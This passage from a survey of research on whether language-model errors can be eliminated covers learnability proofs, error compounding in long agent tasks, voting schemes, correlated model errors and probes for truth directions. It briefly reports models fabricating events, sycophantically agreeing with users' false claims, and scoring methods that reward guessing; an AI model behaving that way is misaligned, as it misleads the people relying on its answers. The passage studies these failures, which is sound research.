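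Suppose that people ask question 0 half of the time, question 1 a quarter of the time, question 2 an eighth of the time, and so on. Question $i$ then has probability $(1/2)^{i+1}$. If a model answers the first $m$ questions correctly and all later ones incorrectly, its error rate is

$$\sum_{i=m}^{\infty}\left(\tfrac12\right)^{i+1}=\left(\tfrac12\right)^{m}$$

With $m=10$ the model is wrong on about one in a thousand questions, and with $m=20$ on about one in a million. In both cases it gets infinitely many questions wrong.

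Suzuki and colleagues then prove that training can bring the error rate as close to zero as anyone likes, whatever the truth is. They make three assumptions:

- Every question has at least one acceptable answer. For a question that mathematics cannot settle, this can be a statement that it cannot.
- The training questions are independent draws from the same distribution as the questions that people ask later.
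- Every training answer is acceptable. (They say that the argument essentially works if only the most common answer to each question is.)

A fourth assumption is that developers have a guarantee about question length, for example that at least 99% of questions have no more than 200 characters. They need this to know in advance how much data is enough. Without it, some finite amount is still enough for any given distribution, but nobody can say beforehand how much.

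The model in the proof stores every training question with its answer and outputs an empty text for anything else. With enough data, it has stored nearly every short question people ask, and long questions are rare.

The amount of data is enormous. Let $A$ be the number of characters in the alphabet, and suppose that a share of at least $1-\varepsilon/2$ of all questions have at most $n$ characters. The memoriser's error rate is then below $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, if the number of training examples exceeds

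$$\frac{2A^{n+1}}{\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{A^{n+1}}{\varepsilon}$$

If the alphabet has 27 characters (the letters and a space) and 99% of questions have at most 20 characters, the formula gives about $10^{34}$ examples for an error rate below 2%, far more than people have ever written. A better algorithm would not avoid this in the worst case, since Suzuki and colleagues prove that the necessary number of examples also grows exponentially with length. They take these numbers to show that a useful theory must assume more about language, not as an estimate of what real models need.

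Their reply is logically sound, because the diagonal proof sets no minimum error rate, but it does less to show that a low rate is achievable. The memoriser works only once its training data covers nearly everything that people will ask, at which point the singleton bound is also close to zero. Scientists often ask about results that appeared after training, which breaks the assumption that training data and questions come from a single distribution. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) argues that errors are inevitable in such an open world, even if developers can reduce them where training and use match.

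Outside information is another way around the diagonal proof. Xu and colleagues say that their theorem for individual models does not apply to a model with a search engine or database, which supplies facts beyond the training examples. Wang and colleagues call retrieval an "absolute escape". They prove that a model makes no errors if it copies its answers from an oracle, but an oracle is by definition always right. In their experiments, retrieval was about 98.6% accurate, and it scored 76.5% in a test with 15% noise in the data.

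### Producing valid statements without knowing the rules

The proofs so far concern answering any question that is asked. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) study an easier task, in which a program produces new valid statements of its own choosing. A "language" in their model is any infinite set of strings, so it could stand for all true statements of some kind. An opponent secretly picks one language from a known collection and reveals its strings one at a time, so that every string eventually appears. After each one, the program must output a string that the opponent has not yet shown. The program succeeds if, from some step onwards, all its outputs belong to the language.

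Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a program can do this for every countable collection, meaning one whose languages can be put in a numbered list. This was surprising because Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had shown earlier that a program often cannot identify the language from such examples.

Suppose the language is either all the integers or all the integers from some minimum upwards, and the examples so far are 3, −5, 10 and −2. A program that always guesses the smallest language that fits, here "from −5 upwards", will keep revising its guess forever if the language is all the integers. If it instead guesses all the integers when the language is "from −5 upwards", no later example will correct it. But it can easily generate valid numbers, because any unseen integer above −5 belongs to every language that fits the examples.

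The general method is cautious in the same way. At each step the program goes further down the list of languages and discards those that the examples contradict. It keeps a remaining language only if that language is contained in every earlier one that still fits the examples, then generates from the smallest language kept. After finitely many steps, the true language is among those kept and any smaller one is contained in it, so all further outputs are valid. The program cannot detect when it has reached this point.

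This caution leads to omissions. In the example, the program avoids −6 and −7, which are valid if the truth is all the integers. If it includes them and the truth is "from −5 upwards", it makes errors that no example will expose. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) and *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) showed that, for many countable collections, no program can reach a point where it makes no more errors and can still produce every valid string.

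The conflict is milder if the program does not have to output the whole target language. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) cites a result by Kleinberg and Wei that, for any countable collection of languages, a program can eventually output half of the target language with only finitely many errors. No program can guarantee more than half, since the opponent may reveal the other half first.

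### Errors that never stop

Panigrahi and colleagues study programs that may keep making errors forever, but at a limited rate. For example, a program that errs at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on never stops making errors, but its error rate falls towards zero, with 1,000 errors in the first million steps. They prove that for some collections, a program can bring its error rate to zero in the limit but cannot stop making errors. For any rate above zero, there is also a collection that a program can generate with that error rate but no lower. In the worst collection, the opponent can prevent a program from ever producing a valid string.

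These collections are all uncountable, so each contains languages that no finite text can describe. The minimum rates are therefore weak evidence about scientific writing. A more practical point in the same work is that a program can keep its error rate per step low by repeating valid strings, even when a large share of the distinct strings it produces are wrong. Similarly, a literature tool that cites the same few famous papers in every answer could have a low error rate per citation but a high one per distinct work cited.

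Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, use the setting of Kalai and Vempala's theorem to ask whether a model can avoid hallucination by giving up calibration. They define innovation as the probability a model gives to statements outside its training data. All the training data is true in this setting, so a model that hallucinates must innovate. They prove that the converse also holds with high probability under the regularity condition that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true.

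The reason is a short calculation. Let $I$ be the innovation rate and $q$ the probability that an unseen statement is true. The expected hallucination rate is then

$$I\,(1-q)$$

If a model gives 20% of its probability to unseen statements and one in a thousand of those is true, about 19.98% of its output will be false on average. Giving up calibration therefore helps only if the model also stops producing new statements. Das and Srivastava conclude that more data alone cannot eliminate hallucination in a model that produces new statements.

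This result has limited relevance to research, which aims to produce new statements, because its setting leaves no room for inference. The setting counts a statement as a fact only if the source could have produced it, so a model trained on Wikipedia counts as hallucinating whenever it writes something that Wikipedia does not contain, even if it is true. The regularity condition also limits the result to arbitrary facts, like Kalai and Vempala's theorem, so it has little bearing on conclusions that a model can derive.

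### Detecting false statements automatically

A system that cannot avoid errors might still detect them. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Montasser and colleagues, 2025) adapts Kleinberg and Mullainathan's game to error detection. In this version, a detector receives examples from an unknown language and must eventually decide whether a model's outputs belong to it.

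If a detector receives only valid examples, detecting errors is exactly as hard as identifying the language, which is impossible for many countable collections of languages. In the example with integers, the detector cannot determine whether −6 is an error or a valid number that the opponent has not yet revealed.

If the detector also receives invalid strings labeled as invalid, detection becomes possible for every countable collection. A label marking −6 as invalid, for example, rules out every language that contains it. The detector can use the first language on the list that agrees with all the labels so far, because each wrong language before the true one will eventually conflict with a label. As with generation, the detector may make mistakes until that happens, and it cannot tell when they have ended.

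The impossibility result applies to detectors that have to learn what is valid from examples, not to checkers that have the rules built in, such as proof assistants.

### Which meaning of "eliminate" each result concerns

None of the results about eliminating every error gives an error rate, and none of the results about a threshold gives a figure for an existing model.

| Meaning of "eliminate" | Source | Result |
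|---|---|---|
| Without exception | Xu and colleagues | No training procedure yields an error-free model for every possible truth |
| Without exception | Wang and colleagues, using Turing's proof | Every program gets some questions wrong or leaves them unanswered |
| Without exception | Kleinberg and Mullainathan | A program can stop making errors after an unknown number of steps, if it chooses what to say |
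| Without exception | Kalavasis and colleagues; Charikar and Pabbaraju | For many collections, it cannot do so and still be able to produce every valid string |
| To a threshold | Suzuki and colleagues | Enough good data brings the error rate below any level above zero |
| To a threshold | Das and Srivastava | A model that writes unseen arbitrary facts has a minimum error rate |
| To a threshold | Panigrahi and colleagues | Some uncountable collections have a minimum error rate |
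| By checking | Banerjee and colleagues | No checker can always turn an output into one exact ideal text |
| By checking | Karbasi and colleagues | A detector can learn to catch errors from labelled mistakes, but often not from valid examples alone |

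## How errors add up in long outputs

Two popular arguments that errors can never be eliminated are based on how a model writes, which proofs from the theory of computation leave out. One is about the formula that produces token probabilities, and the other is about the number of steps in a long output.

### Every token has some probability

A model computes a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores $z_i$ into probabilities:

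$$P_i=\frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The temperature $T$ controls randomness, and low values favour the top-scoring tokens. The exponential of a finite number is always positive, so every token has a positive probability, and so does every possible text, true or false. Yuan argues in *Constraining Probability with Logic* that better prompts, retrieval and training can therefore make errors very rare but never reduce their probability to zero.

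Kalai and Vempala make the same observation about positive probabilities, but add that hallucinations will be rare if their probability is small. For example, if false continuations had a total probability of one in a trillion at each token, a model could write a billion tokens with only about a 0.1% chance of making any error.

The argument also assumes that the program samples from the full distribution. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so it never picks less probable ones. According to *Engineering of Hallucination in Generative AI* (2026), this gives the lowest chance of error on the next token if the model's probabilities are good estimates. But when the most probable token is wrong, the model gives the same wrong answer every time someone asks the same question.

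A hard mask sets the logits of forbidden tokens to minus infinity, which makes their probability exactly zero. Yuan sees masks as the way to get real guarantees. Developers already use them to force output into a fixed format, and a mask could also restrict citations to identifiers in a database, which would rule out fabricated citations but not unsupported ones. However, somebody has to specify what is forbidden, which a grammar can do for a missing bracket, but no rule lists every wrong patient count for a clinical trial.

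### Multiplying small errors

In 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued that errors doom long outputs. If each step goes wrong with probability $e$, the chance that $n$ steps are all correct is

$$(1-e)^n$$

With $e=0.001$, an output of 1,000 steps is entirely correct about 37% of the time, and one of 5,000 steps about 0.7% of the time.

The calculation makes three assumptions. Every step has the same error rate, errors are independent of each other, and a model never corrects one. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, accept similar assumptions for the sake of argument and draw a more hopeful conclusion. They solve for the number of steps $H$ that a model can complete with a success rate of $s$:

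$$H=\frac{\ln s}{\ln(1-e)}$$

A model that gets 99% of steps right can complete a 69-step task about half the time, and one that gets 99.9% right can complete a 693-step task equally often. That difference in accuracy would barely show on a test of short questions, but it allows tasks ten times longer at the same success rate. LeCun's formula therefore sets no fixed limit on length unless the error rate per step, $e$, has a minimum above zero.

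The formula also counts an output as a failure if it contains even one error. At $e=0.001$, an output of 5,000 steps contains five errors on average. One error in a proof can invalidate everything after it, but five wrong entries in a long bibliography don't affect the others. If errors cluster, the same average can result when one output in ten has fifty errors and the other nine have none.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) measured how success falls as tasks get longer, using 10,664 runs of AI agents (models that act over many steps). The decline was roughly geometric, as the formula predicts, but its steepness depended almost as much on the structure of the task as on the model. Among three families of step-by-step tasks, success fell fastest in a cipher task, where one misapplied edit early in the run makes every later step wrong.

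### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested whether the error rate stays constant, using a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that pairs words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn named one word, and the model added its number to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But when seven models with 4 to 32 billion parameters did the task without written-out reasoning, even the best had made a mistake in more than half of its attempts by turn 15. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5% per turn to produce that result, far above the first-turn rate.

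The decline could come from the growing length of the input or from the mistakes in it. To separate these effects, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Models with over 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect when the earlier answers were all correct, but their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. One might expect it of a next-token predictor, since a text full of wrong sums probably continues with another wrong sum. LeCun's formula is too optimistic for these models, because one error makes the next more likely.

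Self-conditioning disappeared in versions of the Qwen3 models that reason before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning teaches these models to get the task right rather than to continue the text. Another possible reason is that the input leaves out their reasoning from earlier turns, so they think about each turn afresh. Deleting old turns from the input also helped ordinary models, but this only works when the task does not depend on those turns.

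Reasoning also let models add more numbers in one go. GPT-5 added 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Large models that had to answer without reasoning first could not get past six. Under LeCun's formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

Addition is very different from research, so Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three more realistic tests of agents. They judged that about 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures in the three tests resembled self-conditioning, with agents repeating an early mistake until the attempt failed. They caution that identifying the wrong step in such a task is often subjective.

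### Self-correction

LeCun's third assumption, that errors are final, strongly affects the result. If a model caught and repaired 90% of its errors, its effective error rate would fall from 0.001 to 0.0001 per step, and the chance of a correct 5,000-step output would rise from 0.7% to 61%.

Asking a model to check itself did not stop errors from adding up in the addition task. Sinha and colleagues told models to verify the running total at every turn and recalculate it if necessary. The Gemma3 models improved at first, but the extra text filled their context window and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, partly because they made arithmetic mistakes while rechecking.

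Training may work better than instructions. Models are pretrained mostly on text they didn't write, so they get little practice at recovering from their own errors. Reinforcement learning can supply that practice by rewarding a correct result after a bad start, an idea that Sinha and colleagues trace to 2015. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) attributes part of AI agents' progress to better adaptation to mistakes.

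### How long a task agents can complete

That measure comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled professionals on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, runs AI agents on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating each agent's success rate to how long the tasks take the professionals. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted success rate is 50%, and its 80% horizon is the length at which that rate is 80%.

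METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning since May 2026 that values above 16 hours are unreliable, because the current set of tasks cannot measure them well. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* copied values for several models below that limit from METR's data file in October 2026:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon if the risk of failure were constant |
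|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 95 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 114 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 232 minutes |

The last column follows from a proposal by the philosopher Toby Ord in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a human would need to do the task, which gives it a half-life like a radioactive atom's. This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of steps. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon.

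In the table, the 80% horizons are a tenth to a fifth as long as the 50% horizons. The estimates are rough (for Claude Opus 4.6, the 95% interval for the 50% horizon runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours), but the gap is in the same direction in all three rows. Ord withdrew the half-life model in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after seeing an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton fitted a curve that allows the risk to change over time and found that it fell for every model.

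A falling risk of failure means more success on very long tasks, and less on short ones, than the half-life model predicts. This is a problem for anyone who needs high reliability, because the tasks that an agent completes 99% of the time are probably shorter than the model suggests. How much shorter is unknown, since two curves fit the data about equally well but one gives a 99% horizon a twentieth as long as the other's. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more very short tasks.

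Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, disputes the idea that the risk falls during a task. The curve could look the same just because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per minute, the other half carry 10%, and neither risk changes. The average risk is 5.5% in the first minute. After half an hour, most attempts at the harder tasks have failed, so the average risk among the surviving attempts is about 1.5%.

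Repeated runs of the same task can help separate these explanations. Zhao reanalysed METR's runs and found no evidence that the risk falls over the course of a task. For five leading models in the older data, the results suggest that the risk rises, or that difficulty grows faster than the time humans need. These conclusions depend on assumptions that cannot be verified from the data, and Zhao discloses that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and coding.

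In METR's example, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always fails on about a third, and has mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every task, six runs would all have the same result on only about 3% of tasks. Running the agent again therefore helps mainly with the tasks where its results vary.

### A million steps without an error

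In some tasks, repetition can almost eliminate errors. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, describe a system called MAKER that solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models almost always failed with more than five or six disks.

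MAKER sends the model a separate request for every move. Each request contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, but no earlier history, which limits self-conditioning. The system samples several answers to each request and accepts the first one that leads every other answer by $k$ votes.

Suppose that the model gives the right answer with probability $p$ and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, which is the worst case for voting. Every sequence of votes that the right answer wins has a mirror image that the wrong answer wins. The first has $k$ more right votes than wrong ones, so it is $(p/(1-p))^k$ times as likely as its mirror image. The error rate per step is therefore

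$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^k}$$

For a model that gets 99% of steps right, each extra vote in the required lead cuts the error rate by a factor of about 99:

| Required lead ($k$) | Error rate per step | Chance that a million steps are all correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 | about 1 in 9,800 | practically zero |
| 3 | about 1 in 970,000 | 36% |
| 4 | about 1 in 96 million | 99% |

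The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, which keeps the cost manageable. Asking for many moves per request would cost far more, because two long answers rarely match exactly.

Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without separate reasoning, which had an error rate on the order of one in 1,000 per step. At exactly that rate, the chance of getting a million steps all correct would be about 37% with a lead of two and 99.9% with a lead of three. They chose three, and the system made every move correctly.

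They also discarded answers that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. About one in a thousand short answers was wrong, compared with about one in ten answers longer than roughly 700 tokens. In one long answer, the model misidentified which moves were legal, found a contradiction and rechecked the same position until it ran out of space. Discarding such an answer takes fewer resources than trying to repair it if the system can query the model again.

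### Why research rarely divides into such steps

Unlike in most research, the puzzle's whole state fits into a short list, and each step has one right answer that the system can compare exactly with other answers. Meyerson and colleagues also supplied the strategy, because they wanted to test execution separately from insight, their term for the ability to come up with ideas and plans. They acknowledge that an ordinary program could solve the puzzle.

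In their view, the central open question is whether important problems can be divided into such small steps. In a preliminary experiment, they let models divide multiplication problems themselves and vote on the divisions. With enough votes, the system solved all the problems with five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. But there are well-known ways to split up multiplication, and it is less clear how to split up the search for a good hypothesis. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. An agent that sees one step at a time would lack that history.

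Voting is also difficult when answers cannot be matched exactly. Two good summaries of a paper almost never use the same words, so something must judge whether they agree, and if that is another model, it can make mistakes too. Voting should suit narrower jobs, such as copying a trial's sample size from its text, because the answer is short and does not depend on a long history. Disagreement between samples can also signal that a model should abstain.

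### Models that make the same mistakes

Voting fails if the wrong answer is the more likely one. With $p=0.4$, a single answer is wrong 60% of the time, and requiring a lead of four votes raises the error rate to 84%. Suppose a model is more likely to give the wrong answer than the right one on an average of one step in a thousand. Extra votes remove nearly all the errors on the other steps but don't correct the errors on these, so all the steps in a 1,000-step output would be correct at best about 37% of the time, as in LeCun's original example.

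A mild case of this occurred in MAKER at step 10,241, which took 18 votes. The wrong answers came from reading one of the stacks from the wrong end, so they gave the top disk as disk 14 instead of disk 2. The right answer eventually won. Meyerson and colleagues could not explain why a few steps had much higher error rates than others. They suggest rewording the prompt between samples or using a mixture of models to make the votes more independent.

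But different models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one covering 71 models and the other 349. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. If they had chosen at random among the wrong answers, they would have agreed 33% and 13% of the time.

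The models may agree partly because some wrong options are more tempting than others. But Kim and colleagues also found that models from the same company agreed more on their errors, and that more accurate models did too, even when their developers and designs differed. A vote among the best available models may therefore contain fewer independent opinions than there are models.

The same problem affects models that check other models. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others. This overrated models less accurate than the grader, because their wrong answers counted as correct when they matched the grader's. It also underrated more accurate models, because their right answers counted as wrong when the grader had got the question wrong. A proof assistant avoids this problem because it applies fixed rules.

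## Whether models carry information about truth

One philosophical argument is that a program trained to predict text has no connection to truth, so even its correct answers are luck. If this is right, it is a deeper reason to distrust models than the mistakes they share, and nothing inside a model could help separate its true statements from its false ones.

### What it takes to track the truth

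To distinguish knowing something from being right by luck, the philosopher Robert Nozick required in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981) that the person would not hold the belief if it were false. A working thermometer that reads 20 degrees passes a similar test, because it would read something else if the room were colder. A thermometer stuck at 20 is sometimes right, but it does not track the temperature.

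Nozick's test can be applied to a model's answers, or to a pattern of activity inside the model, although he wrote about beliefs and philosophers disagree about whether language models have any. Suppose a model names Canberra as the capital of Australia. If Australians had chosen Sydney, atlases and newspapers would have reported that, and a model trained on them would presumably answer "Sydney", so its answer tracks the fact. Now suppose someone asks how many patients dropped out of a small trial that the training text never mentions, and the model answers 12. It would have given the same answer if the true number were 15, so its answer fails the test even if 12 is right.

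A model can therefore track well-documented facts but fail to track rare ones. It also fails when writers share a mistake or when a fact has changed since training.

### The "bullshit" argument

The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater defend the opposite view in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024). They take the term from Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech produced without regard for truth, unlike lying, which requires attention to the truth in order to hide it. Hicks and colleagues argue that language models' output fits this definition because developers design the models to produce convincing text. They call it "soft" bullshit because it does not require an intention to mislead. They also reject the word "hallucination", since the same process produces a model's true and false sentences.

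They accept that a model may be right more often than chance, because the people who wrote its training text were, but they hold that it is still indifferent to the truth. That may be so, but indifference doesn't rule out reliability. People can rely on a thermometer, which has no concern for the temperature, because its reading depends on the temperature.

Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, questions whether a program without a mind can be indifferent to anything. Pebbles that happen to spell "hi" on a beach, for example, are not insincere. Fisher therefore defines bullshitting by how a model produces its answers instead of by its attitude. A model engages in "mindless bullshitting" if it answers factual questions without first assessing whether the content is true. Plain next-word generation meets this definition, but a system that looks up its claims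 before showing them does not.

In October 2023, Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time John Major, a former British prime minister, fell in a pond. It produced a detailed story set in the summer of 1992, although Fisher knew of no such event. In November, the same prompt produced a reply that there was no record of the event. Other users could apparently still get false stories, so the change was not a reliable fix.

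Fisher's definition separates bullshit from error, because a system can produce a true claim without checking it, or a false one after checking a poor source. Fisher says only that "as far as we know" models do not assess the truth of what they generate. Whether they do is an empirical question, and researchers can look for signs of such an assessment inside the model.

In *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) describe the transformer as a "coherence engine" that must always continue the text and cannot abstain. Their example is a prompt that asks how Aristotle's lessons from Galileo influenced his philosophy. A model may respond with a fluent essay, although Aristotle died nearly 1,900 years before Galileo was born.

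Having to produce a next token does not prevent a model from writing "I don't know", which also consists of tokens. Ackermann and Emanuilov also concede that the same model often gives the right dates when asked for them directly, and that current leading models are less likely to make this mistake. A model that can supply the dates contains the information that contradicts its essay, but does not use it while writing.

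### Letting scientists supply the facts

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *To protect science, we must use LLMs as zero-shot translators* that a model tends to repeat whatever appears most often in its training text, which makes its answers a kind of consensus. Human feedback does not solve this, because raters cannot judge claims outside their expertise. Mittelstadt and his colleagues worry more about subtle inaccuracies stated confidently than about obvious inventions.

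They propose that scientists supply the facts and use the model only to change their form. In October 2023, they asked ChatGPT 3.5 to summarize the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. The summary wrongly included explicit consent as a requirement for processing personal data. They then gave ChatGPT a list of facts based on guidance from the British regulator and asked it to summarize the list. The second summary correctly included consent as one of several legal grounds. The same approach could turn data into code for a graph, or convert one laboratory instrument's output into a format that another can read.

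One pair of prompts to an old model illustrates the idea but does not test it. Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge that errors can still occur. For example, a model that writes code for an obscure library may call functions that do not exist unless the user supplies the library's documentation. Still, supplying the facts makes checking easier, because a reader can compare the output with the input and treat anything new as suspect. But scientists must already have the facts, which rules out asking a model to find new studies, one of the most common uses in Elsevier's survey.

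### Why predicting text can reward truth

Many people who write about the world try to get it right, so information about what is true can help to predict what they write. Suppose that a text answers a yes-or-no question about chemistry, the context does not give the answer away, and 90% of writers answer correctly (an invented figure). A model with no information about the chemistry gives each answer a probability of 50%, and its average loss is 1 bit. (This is the pretraining loss with logarithms to base 2.) A model that encodes the right answer can give it 90%, which reduces the loss to

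$$-0.9\log_2 0.9-0.1\log_2 0.1\approx 0.47$$

More generally, let $X$ be the text to predict, $C$ the context and $T$ the truth about the question. The most that information about $T$ can save is

$$I(X;T\mid C)=H(X\mid C)-H(X\mid C,T)$$

Here $H$ is the average loss of the best possible predictor with the given information. The saving is zero if writers are right only half the time. If they all share a misconception, a model predicts their writing best by encoding the misconception.

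The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann argue in *Still no lie detector for language models* (2024) that tracking the truth may help a system predict text. They therefore reject the argument that a system trained to predict text cannot have beliefs. They consider whether language models do track the truth an empirical question.

The formula describes what pretraining rewards, which may differ from what a model learns. A fact that appears once in a huge collection has almost no effect on the average loss, so pretraining barely rewards a model for encoding it.

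Post-training can reward truth more directly. When developers run a model's code against tests, or compare its answer to a maths problem with the known solution, the reward depends on whether the model is right. Sinha and colleagues suggested that this is why reasoning models kept adding correctly after a series of wrong sums. But the objection about human raters still applies where answers are hard to check, and some scoring methods also reward guessing.

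### Early evidence from self-assessment and probes

Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic studied whether models can assess their own answers in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They had a model answer a question, then asked it whether its answer was true. The probability the model gave to "true" helped predict whether the answer was right, especially in larger models (the largest had 52 billion parameters). The predictions improved when the model saw several of its other answers to the same question before judging.

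They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. These predictions carried over only partly to new types of question and were poorly calibrated there. However, the predicted chance of success rose when the researchers added a relevant document to the input, as it should if the prediction depends on whether the model has the information it needs.

Other researchers looked inside the models. As a model processes text, each layer of its network represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict something from these numbers, such as whether a statement is true. A linear probe computes

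$$P(\text{true})=\sigma(w\cdot h)$$

where $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ is a list of weights that the probe learns, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and researchers call it a truth direction if true and false statements lie at opposite ends of it.

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained small neural networks as probes and tested each one on a topic left out of its training. Half the statements were true, and the probes' average accuracy was between 71% and 83%, depending on the model. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) that linear probes could separate true from false statements and often worked on new datasets. They also found that shifting activations along the truth direction could make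 a model treat false statements as true and vice versa, which suggests that the models use the information the probes find.

### Telling truth from wording

A probe can score well by picking up wording that happens to go with true statements. To test for this, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared Marks and Tegmark's results with a classifier that sees only the words of a statement and not the activations. The table shows the share of statements that each classified correctly:

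| Training statements | Test statements | Words only | Probe, 13-billion-parameter model | Probe, 70-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| "Larger than" only | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

The second row probably reflects a shortcut. A statement that begins "Ninety is larger than" is usually true, so a classifier trained on such statements can learn to label a statement true if it starts with a large number. It will then usually be wrong about statements that begin "Ninety is smaller than", most of which are false. The smaller model's probe made nearly the same mistakes as the words-only classifier, and the larger model's probe did little better than guessing. Training on both types of comparison removes the shortcut. A probe trained this way classified 97% of translations correctly.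 Translations have nothing to do with the size of numbers, so the probe had evidently learned more than wording.

Negation causes similar trouble. Levinstein and Herrmann found that Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed on negated versions of the statements. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) offer a partial explanation in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. They probed every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, using statements about cities and arithmetic. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement higher than a random false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 1 is perfect, and 0 means the probe scores every false statement higher than every true one.

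In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, a probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" was nearly perfect on similar statements from the fourth layer onwards. On negated statements, the same probe scored about 0 in layers 4 to 10, but it worked well in the middle layers. Apparently, the early layers represent truth and sentence form together, and later layers separate them. A probe's failure on negation may therefore mean only that the researchers chose the wrong layer.

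### Harder statements and new topics

Choosing a better layer did not help with every task. Poulis and colleagues also used statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. A probe trained on a similar task with only two cities scored 0.57 on these statements, while one trained on the five-city statements scored 0.82, so the model encoded some information about whether they were true, but in a different form. Similarly, probes worked well on arithmetic with one operation but much less well with two or three, and a probe trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three.

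Putting "Is the following correct?" before each statement also made the truth directions for simple facts almost perpendicular to the original ones. Such questions helped some probes generalize. A probe trained on two-operation sums transferred only weakly to simple statements about cities without them, but scored 0.96 on those statements when the prompt included them.

The study used linear probes on a single token and did not compare the results with the models' answers, so it cannot show whether the models lacked the information or stored it somewhere the probes did not test. The harder statements were also longer, which may have contributed to the decline. None of the four models writes out its reasoning before answering, whereas a model that does could work out a count in text.

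Transfer between broader topics is also uneven. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that probes trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions, scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other sets. This might be because the popular answer is often wrong in TruthfulQA but usually right in ordinary question sets. Training probes on several sets together raised the transfer score from 0.66 to 0.91 for Qwen2-7B and from 0.39 to 0.81 for Mistral-7B, but the score stayed at 0.50 for GPT-2, the oldest and smallest model.

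*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found better transfer in a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on any of five types of truth, including empirical and logical truth, worked on the other four. But they failed to detect sycophantic lying, in which a model agrees with a user's false claim. A probe trained on all the datasets did well on all of them, including sycophancy. The model therefore has a general truth direction, but a probe trained on too narrow a set of examples may miss it. Probes transferred better to sycophancy in base models than in their chat versions, which suggests that post-training partly separates agreement with users from other types of truth.

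This matters to a scientist who wants a detector for false statements, because the detector would have to work on claims about new results, in whatever form people ask about them. Developers cannot train it on examples of every kind.

### Truth and common belief

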